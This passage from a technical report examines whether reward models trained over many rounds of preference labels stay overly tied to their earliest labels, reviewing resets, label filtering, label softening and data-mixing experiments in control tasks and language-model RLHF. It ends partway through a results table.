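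The measurements of prediction error are more useful for studying reward models. Late in training, MBPO's reset world models fitted the stored data better than models that were not reset. They also made smaller errors on experience collected by a separately trained, near-optimal SAC agent. A very similar question for reward models is whether a reset improves their ranking of outputs from policies better than those that produced most of the labels.

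Qiao and colleagues also tried a version of the data swap, but it is weaker than the original. They saved the policy of a poorly performing MBPO agent and used it to fill a new agent's store. The new agent learned faster and had a more accurate world model than the comparison agent, which started with data from random actions. But the new agent had better early data as well as new weights, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

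### Where the parallel with reward models fails

World models get far more information from each data point than reward models do. Each step of experience supplies a full next state to predict, usually several numbers, whereas a preference label records one choice between two whole clips or responses. World models also have many more data points. An MBPO run on Hopper collects 130,000 steps, while the control experiments by Hu and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 labels.

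It is unclear whether these differences make resets more or less useful for reward models. A network can memorise a few hundred labels more easily than 130,000 transitions, so a small reward model should be more prone to overfitting its first round. But after a reset, the model must relearn the task from those same few labels, so each reset also harms its performance more.

Iterated RLHF with a handful of rounds also gives a reward model far fewer chances to overfit old data than MBPO gives its world model. MBPO updates its world model 520 times during a Hopper run at the default rate, and 5,200 times at ten times that rate. Each update appears to be a session of training on the stored data, not a single gradient step, so these rates can't be compared directly with SAC's replay ratios.

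World-model resets may not help in general either. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) applied them to MBPO on another set of control tasks and concluded that lost plasticity was not the main reason for the world model's poor accuracy. Resetting the other networks every 20,000 steps didn't fix MBPO's poor performance. In most tasks, the agent never improved on its random starting policy.

### Old data that has become false

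The experiments so far kept all or most of the old data, which remained accurate because the environment didn't change. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, however, Yang (2026) trained DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, to make a simulated robot walk, and then abruptly doubled gravity or halved the strength of the robot's motors. One agent carried on as before. Another kept its weights but discarded all but the latest 10,000 of about 150,000 stored steps. A third reinitialised the part of the world model that predicts how states change. The table shows average returns over three seeds.

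| Change and period afterwards | No response | Reset dynamics model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double gravity, first 30,000 frames | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Double gravity, next 60,000 frames | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Half motor strength, first 30,000 frames | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Half motor strength, next 60,000 frames | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding the data gave the fastest recovery, and resetting the model later caught up to within the variation between seeds. The evidence is thin because it comes from one task, and all the seeds branched from one trained agent. Yang also does not say clearly whether the agent with the reset model kept its old data, so it is difficult to say how much a reset can help while false data remain.

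The nearest equivalent for a reward model is a change in what judges want, such as a new rule about how long answers should be, which would make some old labels wrong. The case for discarding labels is much weaker when only the policy changes. Yang found that discarding data that was still useful led to a lower return. After a milder change, to 1.5 times the original gravity, the agent that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716.

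## Evidence from reward models in simulated control tasks

Control researchers train reward models over many rounds, usually on between a hundred and a few thousand labels. Few of these studies were designed to test whether the first labels continue to influence the model too much, but several provide relevant evidence.

### PEBBLE's training loop

Most recent methods build on PEBBLE, by Lee and colleagues, which starts without any labels. The agent first earns an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the judge's first comparisons show varied behaviour. PEBBLE then follows the warm-start cycle described earlier, in which the updated reward model rescores all the agent's stored experience after each labelling session.

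The rescoring lets the agent reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues had chosen on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience, because these cope better with a changing reward. SAC, the agent in PEBBLE, learns from its whole store of experience, where the old rewards would be out of date without rescoring. *B-Pref* supports both kinds of agent. It empties the store when the algorithm is on-policy, but keeps the labels in either case.

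Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) list typical settings in *RIME*, which presents a version of PEBBLE designed to cope with wrong labels. The reward model is an ensemble of three small networks, each with three layers of 256 units, and the clips are 50 steps long. Sessions occur every 20,000 steps for the walker and cheetah, every 30,000 for the quadruped and every 5,000 for the robot-arm tasks. The table shows the label budgets for runs in which fewer than 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the other settings.

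| Task | Labels in total | Labels per session | Sessions | Steps until labels run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 50 | 10 | 200,000 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 50 | 10 | 200,000 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 300,000 |
| Button Press, Sweep Into | 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,000,000 |

After about 200,000 training steps, a walker's reward model stops changing but still supplies all the walker's rewards. The model may then fit current behaviour badly simply because the labels have ended, and resetting its weights would not fix this.

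Cheng and colleagues keep PEBBLE's warm start on all labels but filter the labels first. The online method in *STAR*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, also uses a warm start on all labels.

### Why this setup favours early labels

In the walker's first session, a network with more than 130,000 weights between its hidden layers trains on 50 labels. It can easily fit all of them using accidental details of the clips. PEBBLE's algorithm doesn't specify the number of gradient steps per session. If each session makes 50 passes over the stored labels, the network trains on the first 50 labels 50 times before any others are added, and 500 times by the end of the tenth session. It trains on the last 50 labels only 50 times.

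If the number of minibatches per session is fixed instead, the first session's labels make up 29 per cent of the examples drawn over ten sessions, and the last session's make up 1 per cent. Over 200 sessions, the first session's share drops to about 3 per cent, but the first tenth of the labels still accounts for 33 per cent of the examples.

Most of those extra passes probably change little, because a label the network already fits produces almost no gradient. The passes in the first session or two matter more because they form the features that later training builds on. A small first session is therefore a bigger concern than the uneven totals.

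Early labels can also affect which clips are labelled later. The agent trains on the first session's reward model for 20,000 steps, and the second session's clips show what it learned to do. If the first model rewarded leaning forward, the judge will mostly compare clips of the agent leaning forward. A reward model trained from scratch on those labels would still lack information about upright walking. The data swap described earlier removes this effect, but it also excludes any benefit from a better reward model steering the agent towards more useful clips.

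### PoLiCER

Heo et al. are unusual in blaming early labels specifically. Their method, PoLiCER, chooses clips that are likely under the current policy, for much the same reason as Hu and colleagues. But they argue that doing only this gives the agent guidance that is too local. The reward model tends to overfit to early feedback, which leads to overestimated values. PoLiCER therefore selectively resets the reward estimator and its associated Q-function (the critic) during training, depending on the critic's output. Heo et al. report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods across various movement and manipulation tasks.

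This is the closest match in control research to the failure this report examines, and the remedy acts on the reward model itself. But the abstract gives no formula for the trigger and no scores with and without the reset, so the reported advantage can only be attributed to the method as a whole. Some of it may come from the choice of clips, which improved results without any reset in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

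A trigger based on the critic needs no extra labels, but it detects problems in the reward model only indirectly. If the reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1, as in PEBBLE, and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy can earn a discounted total above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, excluding SAC's bonus for varied actions. A critic output of 150 must therefore be wrong, whatever state the reward model is in. An output of 80 could mean that the agent is doing well by the judge's standards, that the reward model is scoring unfamiliar behaviour too generously, or that the critic is overestimating the value of actions missing from its data, as Voelcker and colleagues found in ordinary agents.

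Resetting the reward model and the critic together makes practical sense. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the average score, so a newly trained reward model can rank clips the same way as the old one while scoring every step 0.5 higher. With a discount factor of 0.99, that changes the correct value of every state by 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. A critic carried over from the old reward model would be wrong in every state, even though the preferred behaviour had not changed.

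But resetting both networks together doesn't show which one caused the problem. Resets helped SAC agents that trained on the true reward, so resetting the Q-function could improve PoLiCER even if nothing were wrong with its reward model. Separating the two effects would require four versions: no reset, a reset of the reward model only, a reset of the Q-function only, and a reset of both. When resetting only the reward model, the experimenter would also need to rescale the new model's scores to the old mean and spread. Otherwise, the jump just described would affect the Q-function and make the reset look worse than it is.

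Even a clear gain from resetting only the reward model wouldn't prove that it had lost plasticity. Retraining on all stored labels would also even out how often the network trains on old and new labels, and remove features formed on the first 50 labels. Either change could explain the gain. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that more recent research on agents has moved from early overfitting, the explanation Heo et al. give, towards causes that researchers can measure inside the network.

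PoLiCER's way of choosing clips may also make the problem worse than it would be in plain PEBBLE. It takes clips from the current policy, and these lack variety, so the first session covers only what the agent was doing at the time. The case for a reset may therefore be stronger for methods that query current behaviour, as most iterated RLHF does.

### Overfitting to few labels

Bai and colleagues explain much the same symptoms differently. They say the reward model overfits because it has too few labels, regardless of when those labels arrived, and they address the overfitting without a reset.

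Their argument begins with the fact that unanimous labels push the score gap towards infinity. The tanh output does limit the gap, but only to 100 for two clips of 50 steps, which is far too loose to help. Bai and colleagues therefore soften the labels. Instead of a target probability of 1 for the preferred clip, they use 1 − ε, and ε instead of 0 for the other. The loss on a pair is then lowest at a gap of

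ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The best gap is about 2.2 with ε = 0.1 and about 4.6 with ε = 0.01. These values follow from the earlier formula for conflicting labels, ln(a/b), as if one label in every ten or every hundred disagreed with the rest.

The other half of STAR concerns the agent. A second critic learns values using only actions in the replay buffer, and a penalty keeps the policy close to actions to which that critic assigns high values. Bai and colleagues tested each part alone and both together, and PoLiCER's joint reset needs the same kind of comparison. The cheetah figures are returns, and the others are success rates in per cent.

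| Task | Neither | Softened labels only | Policy penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Window Open | 10.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Sweep Into | 41.6 | 51.4 | 59.7 | 81.2 |

Softening the labels helped on all three tasks, so the reward model was part of the problem. But on each task, the policy penalty alone helped more than softened labels alone. If the same holds for PoLiCER, much of the benefit of its reset might come from the Q-function.

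Over six online tasks with five runs each, STAR averaged 94 per cent of the score of a SAC agent trained on the true reward. The best earlier method averaged 70 per cent, and PEBBLE averaged 53 per cent. The cheetah, Button Press and Window Open agents had only 100 labels each. Bai and colleagues plotted the learned reward over time for two tasks, and in both it followed the true reward more closely when the labels were softened.

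They also found that tasks with more labels did best with a smaller ε, and they take this as a sign that overfitting eases as labels accumulate. That fits their diagnosis, but it doesn't rule out a special role for early labels, because a bigger budget usually adds later labels too, making the first session a smaller share of the total. Holding the total at 500 labels and varying how many arrive in the first session would separate the effect of early labels from that of the total number.

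Softened labels might still weaken an anchor, because a model that has learned a gap of 2.2 has less to undo when later labels contradict it than one that has learned a gap of 10. But for any ε below one half, the item with more labels still ranks first. In the example of 400 early labels against 100 late ones, setting ε = 0.1 lowers the predicted probability of the early winner from 80 to 74 per cent. Ash and Adams tried a closely related treatment, penalising confident predictions in image classifiers, and the warm-started network still performed worse than the freshly started one.

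Cheng and colleagues had tried softened labels a year earlier, with much poorer results. They added label softening to PEBBLE at a strength equivalent to ε = 0.05, with 30 per cent of the labels wrong. The walker's score fell from 431 to 425 and the quadruped's from 125 to 117. Success at Button Press rose from 22.0 to 27.8 per cent, well within the spread between runs, and success at Hammer fell from 8.6 to 4.2 per cent.

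The two results need not conflict. Bai and colleagues' scripted judge made no mistakes, and several of their agents had 100 labels, while Cheng and colleagues used between 1,000 and 80,000. If 30 per cent of labels on similar pairs are wrong, the best reward gap is only ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The cap of 2.9 set by ε = 0.05 would then matter only for labels that the network had memorised individually.

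### Good and bad starting points

In RIME, Cheng and colleagues train the reward model to reproduce the artificial exploration reward before the judge has labelled anything. The label sessions then start from those weights instead of random ones. They call this a "warm start", but they don't mean continuing from the previous round's weights.

RIME aims to fix a drop in performance that occurs when exploration ends and learning from labels begins. At that point, PEBBLE keeps the policy learned during exploration but resets the Q-function. The new Q-function then learns from a reward model that has seen only a few labels, some of them wrong. This can erase what the policy learned while exploring. In RIME, the reward model already agrees with the exploration reward, so the agent can keep its Q-function too.

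RIME also filters labels. It drops a label if the current reward model gives the judge's choice too low a probability, and reverses the label if that probability is below one in a thousand. The table shows means and standard deviations over five runs, with 10 or 30 per cent of labels wrong. Walker figures are returns, and Button Press figures are success rates in per cent.

| Version | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong | Button Press, 10% wrong | Button Press, 30% wrong |
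|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 | 93.1 ± 10.6 | 22.0 ± 13.8 |
| With pretrained reward model | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 | 92.7 ± 11.8 | 25.8 ± 16.2 |
| With label filter | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 | 97.2 ± 4.6 | 64.7 ± 26.5 |
| With both | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

Pretraining the reward model had little effect by itself, and all four differences from PEBBLE are smaller than the standard deviations. Combined with the filter, it made a large difference to the walker, because the filter relies on the model's predictions from the first session. So a reward model can benefit from weights learned on another task, although some of the benefit may come from the Q-function that pretraining allows the agent to keep. The result isn't direct evidence about weights learned from early preference labels.

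The filter is more relevant to anchoring than the pretraining is. It accepts labels that agree with the current model, so if the model had become overconfident in its first labels, the filter would discard or reverse later ones that could correct it. Cheng and colleagues partly allow for this by loosening the threshold when the model's disagreement with the labels varies a lot from one label to the next, which can be a sign of new kinds of behaviour. But this allowance shrinks by two-thirds during training, so, all else equal, the filter is stricter with late labels than with early ones.

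For example, suppose the largest loss on trusted labels in the previous update was 0.1 and the standard deviation of the surprise is 0.5. At the start of the schedule, the filter drops a label only if the model gave the judge's choice a probability below about 2 per cent. By the end, the cutoff is about 6 per cent, so a correct label to which the model gave 4 per cent would be kept in an early session but dropped in a late one.

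With an error-free judge, RIME's filter could only remove or reverse correct labels, so it should have done visible damage if anchoring were severe in these tasks. It apparently did not. RIME scored 959 on the walker against PEBBLE's 877, and 678 against 620 on the quadruped. Both solved Button Press every time, and RIME was ahead on Hammer, though with wide spreads. This is indirect evidence that PEBBLE-style reward models rarely end up confidently wrong about new clips, but it isn't conclusive, because RIME's pretrained reward model may have offset some harm from the filter.

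*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a harsher test of a method that adds a reward supplied in advance by the developer to a correction that a network learns from preferences. The supplied reward was the opposite of what the judge wanted, and it dominated the total reward for about the first 30,000 steps. Within 50,000 steps, however, the combined model's preferences agreed with those derived from the true reward nearly 100 per cent of the time.

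New labels can therefore correct a thoroughly misleading start. But the misleading part was a fixed term outside the network, and the network that learned the correction had no earlier bad training to undo, so the experiment is closer to a fresh start with a bad prior than to a warm start. In a reward model anchored to early labels, the error would be in the same weights that have to learn the correction.

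### When the model knows only recent behaviour

A reward model can also fail by fitting late behaviour at the expense of early behaviour. *FLoRA* (2025) addresses how to adapt a robot's reward model to a new style of behaviour. It warns that overfitting to only some of the possible situations can cause catastrophic forgetting in the reward model, which makes the policy perform worse. It proposes keeping the original reward model and letting the new preferences change only a small number of parameters.

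In low-rank adaptation, the usual form of this technique, the developer freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. With thin matrices of width 4, a 256-by-256 layer has 2,048 trainable parameters instead of 65,536. The new labels can therefore shift the model's scores in only a few directions, which protects old preferences that are still right. It also preserves old preferences that are wrong, so this method would be the wrong choice for a developer who suspects that the old preferences are the problem.

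McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) show in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that late data can outweigh early data even when every label is kept. They trained a simulated cheetah and its reward model together, in a loop like that of Christiano and colleagues. Then they froze the reward model, trained a new agent on it from random weights, and measured both agents by the true reward. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied only how long the original agent trained between them, for totals of up to eight million steps. For each total, they ran the loop ten times and trained five new agents on each finished reward model.

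The original agents did better with more training, but the new agents did worse. In an example run with one million steps, the labelled clips covered a wide range of quality. With eight million steps, the agent improved so much between sessions that most of the clips showed good performances. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the reward model then overfits to good running and gives poor guidance to a new agent, which still falls over and has to learn to run. In their smaller tabular environments, however, more training did not significantly increase the failures.

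An anchored reward model would show the opposite pattern. It would guide an agent well early in training, because it is accurate on early behaviour, but would misjudge the trained agent. Most studies measure only the original agent, so they would detect anchoring but miss the failure McKinney and colleagues described. Discarding early labels to reduce anchoring could also cause that failure, because those labels are often the only ones about poor performances. The risk is greatest for a developer who plans to train a new agent on the finished reward model or to reset the agent's policy during training.

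*PB²* (2025) argues that methods that train a single policy show the judge increasingly similar clips, so the reward model learns from less diverse examples as training goes on. People also judge nearly identical clips inconsistently, so late labels in such a run are noisier and cover less varied clips. A reward model that relied more on its early labels for that reason would be weighting the evidence correctly.

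Using several reward networks may make scores more reliable for behaviour that the labels don't cover. In a small environment with two rooms, McKinney and colleagues' agents mostly stayed in the rewarded room, so the reward model had few labels about the other room and sometimes gave it spuriously high scores. New agents trained on a single network's scores varied widely in performance, and some earned almost no reward. When the scores were averaged over five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five. PEBBLE and its successors use three networks, which may be one reason their reward models work as well as they do with a narrow set of labels.

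## Evidence from reward models in iterated RLHF of language models

Reward models for text start from pretrained weights, go through few rounds and often see each label only once. Each of these should make anchoring less likely than in control tasks. None of the experiments below compares a warm-started reward model with a freshly started one trained on the same labels, so they can't settle the question. But some test whether keeping old labels in the training data harms a reward model, and others update one network many times without a reset.

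### Restarting every 400 batches or not at all

Asghari and colleagues come closest to comparing update schedules. Their policy is a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters, and the judge is a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The judge's scores for two responses give a Bradley-Terry probability, from which the researchers sample the preference label, so the lower-scored response sometimes wins. Each of the 200,000 training prompts appears only once. To evaluate a policy, the researchers average the judge's probability of preferring that policy's answers to those of policy 0 over 1,000 unseen prompts.

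Periodic RLHF, which starts fresh every 400 batches, and online RLHF, which updates after every batch, both did much better than an offline baseline whose labels all came from policy 0's responses. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates but do not quantify the gap between periodic and online training. Their headline result is for an extension of online RLHF that asks the judge about pairs on which 100 small output networks disagree. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this extension matched the offline baseline's result with 200,000.

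The periodic and online schedules may train the reward model in almost the same way. In the offline baseline, each batch of labels produces one update, so batch 1 moves the initial weights φ₀ to φ₁, batch 2 moves φ₁ to φ₂, and so on. Periodic RLHF resets the weights and repeats this procedure on all the batches collected so far. Suppose the second fit takes its 800 batches in the order they arrived, with the same optimiser settings as the first fit. Its first 400 updates would then repeat the first fit exactly and reproduce the weights that the reset discarded, so the reset would have no effect on training from batch 401 onwards.

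If the second fit shuffles the batches or stretches its learning-rate schedule over the longer run, its weights will differ from those of a continued model. But each fit passes over every label only once, so neither involves the long training on a small early dataset that harmed Ash and Adams's image classifiers.

A gap between the two win-rate curves would therefore be weak evidence about starting weights. The two methods differ much more in how they handle the policy. Periodic RLHF restarts the policy from policy 0 after each refit, then collects the next 25,600 comparisons from a single policy. Online RLHF keeps its policy and updates it after every 64 comparisons. It also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 sampled responses, while periodic RLHF uses random pairs.

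Asghari and colleagues do not measure how well either reward model can fit new labels, so they could have missed a slow loss of plasticity. They project that one million labels collected with their exploration method would match one billion collected offline. In batches of 64, one million labels means about 15,600 updates to the same network, five times as many as they ran. The projection extends a smooth curve fitted to the win rates, so it assumes that the reward model will still learn normally after that many updates.

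### A collapse cured by changing the policy update

If a reward model loses plasticity during online training, the policy trained on it should eventually get worse too. This roughly matches what Asghari and colleagues report about earlier online methods, whose performance collapses after some number of batches. Developers can return to a policy saved before the collapse, or lower the learning rate to delay it, but both options gave worse results than the fix Asghari and colleagues found.

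The fix is a small change to the policy's update. For each pair of responses, the update raises or lowers the probability of a response Y in proportion to p − ½, where p is the reward model's predicted probability that Y beats the other response. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, so the update is proportional to p − ½ + ε instead.

If the reward model gives response A a 70 per cent chance of beating B, the signal without the nudge is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. A nudge of 0.05 changes these to +0.25 and −0.15. The policy still moves towards A, but the two signals no longer cancel, so training on average reinforces the responses that the policy already writes. This helps, possibly because lowering the probability of a response must raise the probability of others, including some worse than either A or B.

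This result is evidence against loss of plasticity in the reward model as the cause of the collapse. The reward model kept the same update rule and continued training without a reset. If it had lost the ability to learn from new labels, adding a constant to the policy's signal should not have restored that ability.

This evidence is indirect, however. The nudge changes which responses the policy writes, and so which responses the judge compares. The reward model's errors may also have set off the collapse, and the nudge may only have made the policy robust to them. Testing this would require saving the reward model just before a collapse and checking how quickly it learns new labels.

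### Old and new labels over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues varied the labels while keeping the reward model's starting point fixed. They ran four rounds and collected labels for 1,000 instructions in each, with a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The policy (410 million parameters) and the trained reward models (70 or 160 million) came from Pythia, a family of small open language models.

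The researchers measured how the judge's score for the policy's answers changed with the policy's distance from policy 0, defined as the average of log(π/π₀). In round 1, scores fell below zero once that distance passed about 200, which is clear overoptimisation. By round 4, scores stayed positive even at large distances with all three ways of combining labels, as long as the policy restarted from policy 0. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

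Training on all the labels gave the best policies, particularly at distances between 50 and 200. Training on a sample of fixed total size from every round's labels came next, slightly ahead of training on the newest labels alone.

Using all the labels may have worked better only because it gave the reward model more data and longer training. By round 4, the full dataset had 4,000 labels, while the other two had 1,000 each. With five passes and batches of 32, the reward model made 625 updates on the full dataset but only about 156 on either of the smaller ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the old labels were as useful as new ones would have been.

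The other comparison holds the number of labels constant. In round 4, the sampled dataset contained about 250 labels from each round, so three-quarters of its labels were for outputs from earlier policies. Replacing 750 of the newest labels with these older ones did no visible harm and may have helped a little. If early labels had seriously harmed the reward model, training on only the newest labels should have worked better. The difference was small, though, and the newest-only version ran with four random seeds instead of the usual eight.

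Old labels may have been unusually useful in this design because the policy restarted from policy 0 each round. As it improved, the policy again produced answers like those judges had compared in round 1, and the reward model had to score them correctly. A policy that continues from the previous round produces fewer such answers, so old labels may be less useful there.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to carry information forward by combining the reward models from all the rounds so far. One version averaged the models' scores, and another averaged their weights. In round 4, the round 1 model counted for a quarter of the average in both versions. With the 70-million-parameter models, neither version clearly improved on using the newest reward model alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores worked much better and came close to training on all the labels, as did taking the lowest score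 that any of the models gave.

None of these comparisons can detect loss of plasticity in a reward model. Each reward model was trained briefly from the same checkpoint, so none inherited the previous one's weights. The results would look the same even if continuing from those weights would have badly impaired the next model.

### Where early damage lasted

Wolf and colleagues found early damage that later training failed to undo, in the policy rather than the reward model. They tested three starting points for the policy in each round: policy 0, the previous round's final policy, and a mixture of the previous round's initial and final policy weights.

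Restarting from policy 0 was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round's result overoptimised in the early rounds and did not recover, and their average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. The weight mixtures improved steadily on average and worked better with the larger reward model, but they could not correct runs that had overoptimised badly.

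The reward model restarted in every condition, so weights carried over from earlier reward models can't explain this difference. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied. Reinforcement learning compares the scores of sampled answers, so it has little to compare when a policy writes nearly the same answer every time. Such a policy can get stuck even if its network could still learn from other data. A policy's failure to recover therefore isn't evidence that the reward model can't learn.

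*Llama 2* describes a different kind of damage to the policy, forgetting. Up to the third version of the chat model, developers trained each version only on selected answers from the one before. The third version became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry, because the older data had been discarded. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data largely fixed the problem.

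A reward model that barely changes between rounds may have reached a stable point rather than lost its ability to learn. Wolf and colleagues connect iterated RLHF to performative prediction, the study of predictors that influence their own future data. They call a reward model performatively stable if training a policy on it, labelling that policy's answers and refitting the reward model gives back the same reward model. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to converge to such a point under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often breaks that condition, so the reward model may keep shifting from round to round without any fault in its network.

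### What developers have reported

Dong and colleagues complained in 2024 that the training details behind Claude and Llama 2 were not fully available to outside researchers, but the main reports from 2022 to 2024 give some of the relevant facts.

| Report | Starting point of the reward model | Labels | Fresh or warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | A language model with some general preference training | Old and new labels | A new model each round |
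| *Llama 2* | A chat model checkpoint | The developers' growing collection, mixed with public datasets | Not stated in the account of reward modelling |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | The pretrained checkpoint | All labels so far, except near-ties | A fresh start, by implication |

The first of these reports, from Anthropic, includes a useful experiment on the makeup of the dataset. Anthropic collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from an initial model and 52,000 from a system that used a reward model to choose the best of several answers. Over about five weeks, it collected another 22,000 from RLHF policies that it updated roughly weekly. In the combined dataset, 37 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons came from the initial model and 19 per cent from the RLHF policies.

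The developers trained two 52-billion-parameter reward models on datasets of equal size to separate the effect of newer data from that of more data. One dataset contained the 44,000 initial comparisons, and the other contained about 15,000 from each of the three sources. They then trained a policy on each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

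A dataset containing only early labels can therefore limit a policy, even when the reward model starts afresh and has lost no plasticity. Wolf and colleagues found that a dataset of only the newest labels was no better than an even sample from every round. Together, the two experiments favour mixing old and new labels over using only one or the other, at least when the developer retrains the policy from its original starting point. Anthropic reports that the quality of its crowdworkers' judgements probably improved during the project, which may confound its comparison.

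In the same report, the final reward model, trained on data from all three sources, correctly predicted 74 per cent of held-out labels for the initial model's answers, 70 per cent for the best-of-several system's and 67 per cent for the RLHF policies'. Anthropic's researchers attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good answers apart. An anchored reward model would show the same pattern, but this one was newly trained, so weights inherited from earlier rounds can't be the cause.

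Results from *Llama 2* show how large that effect can be. On the developers' helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 per cent of pairs in which they had rated one response "significantly better", and on 54.7 per cent of near-ties, where they had rated one response negligibly better or were unsure. The model's accuracy would be 67.7 per cent on a test set split equally between these two groups, and 61.2 per cent if near-ties made up three-quarters of it. Since near-ties became more common as Llama 2's chat models improved, accuracy on successive batches could have fallen by several points without any change in the reward model's ability.

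*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it isn't trained on the new policy's answers, and the Llama 2 team collected fresh comparisons before each new round of tuning. The team also kept the old ones. It even kept public datasets of comparisons between other models' answers, which it had used to get the first reward models working, because it saw no sign that these did any harm. The paper notes that the public data might also make the reward model harder to exploit.

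Llama 2's reward models were initialized from chat model checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the chat model. This is not clearly a fresh start or a warm start. A checkpoint from before RLHF carries nothing from earlier preference labels, but the latest chat model was trained against previous reward models, so early labels could still have some influence through its weights. In both cases, the new reward model doesn't inherit a preference head.

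### Different data for the reward model and the policy

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the clearest account of how preference labels become outdated. Meta ran six rounds of post-training. In each, it trained the reward model on all the preference data available, but trained the policy mainly on the newest batches, using direct preference optimisation. According to the report, recent labels better match the answers of the policy being trained.

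In this system, the developers used the reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 answers from the latest chat model for each prompt, then used the chosen answers for supervised fine-tuning. Old labels may be less of a problem in this role than in reinforcement learning. Choosing among 30 answers from a fixed policy can exploit an error in the reward model only as far as those answers allow, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy towards answers that exploit it.

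Meta's developers discarded pairs that annotators had rated as similar in quality. This filter could give early labels slightly more weight if it removed a larger share of comparisons from later rounds. The developers also used harder prompts and collected more data as the rounds progressed, which would have the opposite effect. The report does not break the final dataset down by round, so it is impossible to tell which effect was larger.

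At each stage of training, including reward modelling, Meta averaged the weights of models from experiments with different data or settings. One of the options that Wolf and colleagues tested was similar, but it averaged reward models from successive rounds rather than models within a stage.

These reports describe practice only up to 2024. They favour retraining on old and new labels together, but they don't compare that choice with a warm start.

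### Repeated passes over the same labels

One practical reason to avoid warm starts on all the labels is that they train the reward model on old labels again, which could lead to overfitting. Llama 2's developers trained their reward models for a single pass over the data for this reason, and Anthropic's developers also typically used one pass. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues likewise reported that several passes quickly overfitted the reward model and visibly worsened its loss on held-out labels.

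Warm-starting a reward model on all the labels collected so far makes repeated passes hard to avoid. With one pass a week, a single reward model would have seen the first of Llama 2's 14 weekly batches 14 times and the last one once. If a second or third pass causes overfitting, the network would memorise the first few batches. The language models in *LLM2LLM* apparently overfitted their original examples in a similar way when training continued from round to round.

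This is the most plausible route to primacy bias in a text reward model, and it doesn't require loss of plasticity. A developer could avoid it by restarting the reward model and training it for a single pass over all the labels. An incremental update that uses each label once, as in online RLHF, would also avoid it, but would include no old data to protect against forgetting.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained process reward models, which judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of comparing whole answers. In a small-scale experiment, they used one such model to select solutions for labelling and repeatedly retrained it on all the labels collected so far. They observed instability that they could not diagnose, and the resulting models were no better than those trained without the repeated updates.

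This could have been a sign of anchoring, but other explanations are at least as likely. The model's scores helped determine which solutions entered its own training set, and the selection favoured wrong solutions that it scored highly. A small change in its scores could therefore change the next batch of data considerably, and retraining could then change the scores again. Even a model whose weights were reset before each retraining could be unstable for this reason. Lightman and colleagues also retrained a larger model several times during their main data collection, which produced their best results.

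### Updating the reward model at every step

Some recent methods update the reward model throughout policy training instead of between rounds. This produces far more updates than six rounds of retraining, so any harm from continuing with the same weights should be more likely to appear. However, besides saving computation, the methods described here need fewer labels because they generate their own training pairs from the reward model's scores.

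*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. A new attention module combines the policy's last-layer activity with the reward model's own representation of each answer, and the scoring head turns the result into a reward. At the start of training, the reward depends mostly on the reward model's own representation, and the policy's activity gains influence as training goes on.

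After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group as the winner and loser of a comparison. It trains the new module and the scoring head on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a term that spreads out the scores within a group. The large language model inside the reward model stays frozen.

The frozen reward model correctly ranked 72.3 per cent of pairs in the test set of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Adding the untrained module lowered accuracy to 68.3 per cent with one policy and 69.2 per cent with another. By the end of policy training, accuracy had risen to 77.4 and 78.6 per cent. The table shows how this affected policies trained with RLOO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The dialogue figures are length-adjusted win rates for a policy with eight billion parameters, and the summarisation figures are unadjusted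 win rates for a policy with 2.8 billion.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| More training on preference data beforehand, then frozen | 30.5% | 67.3% |
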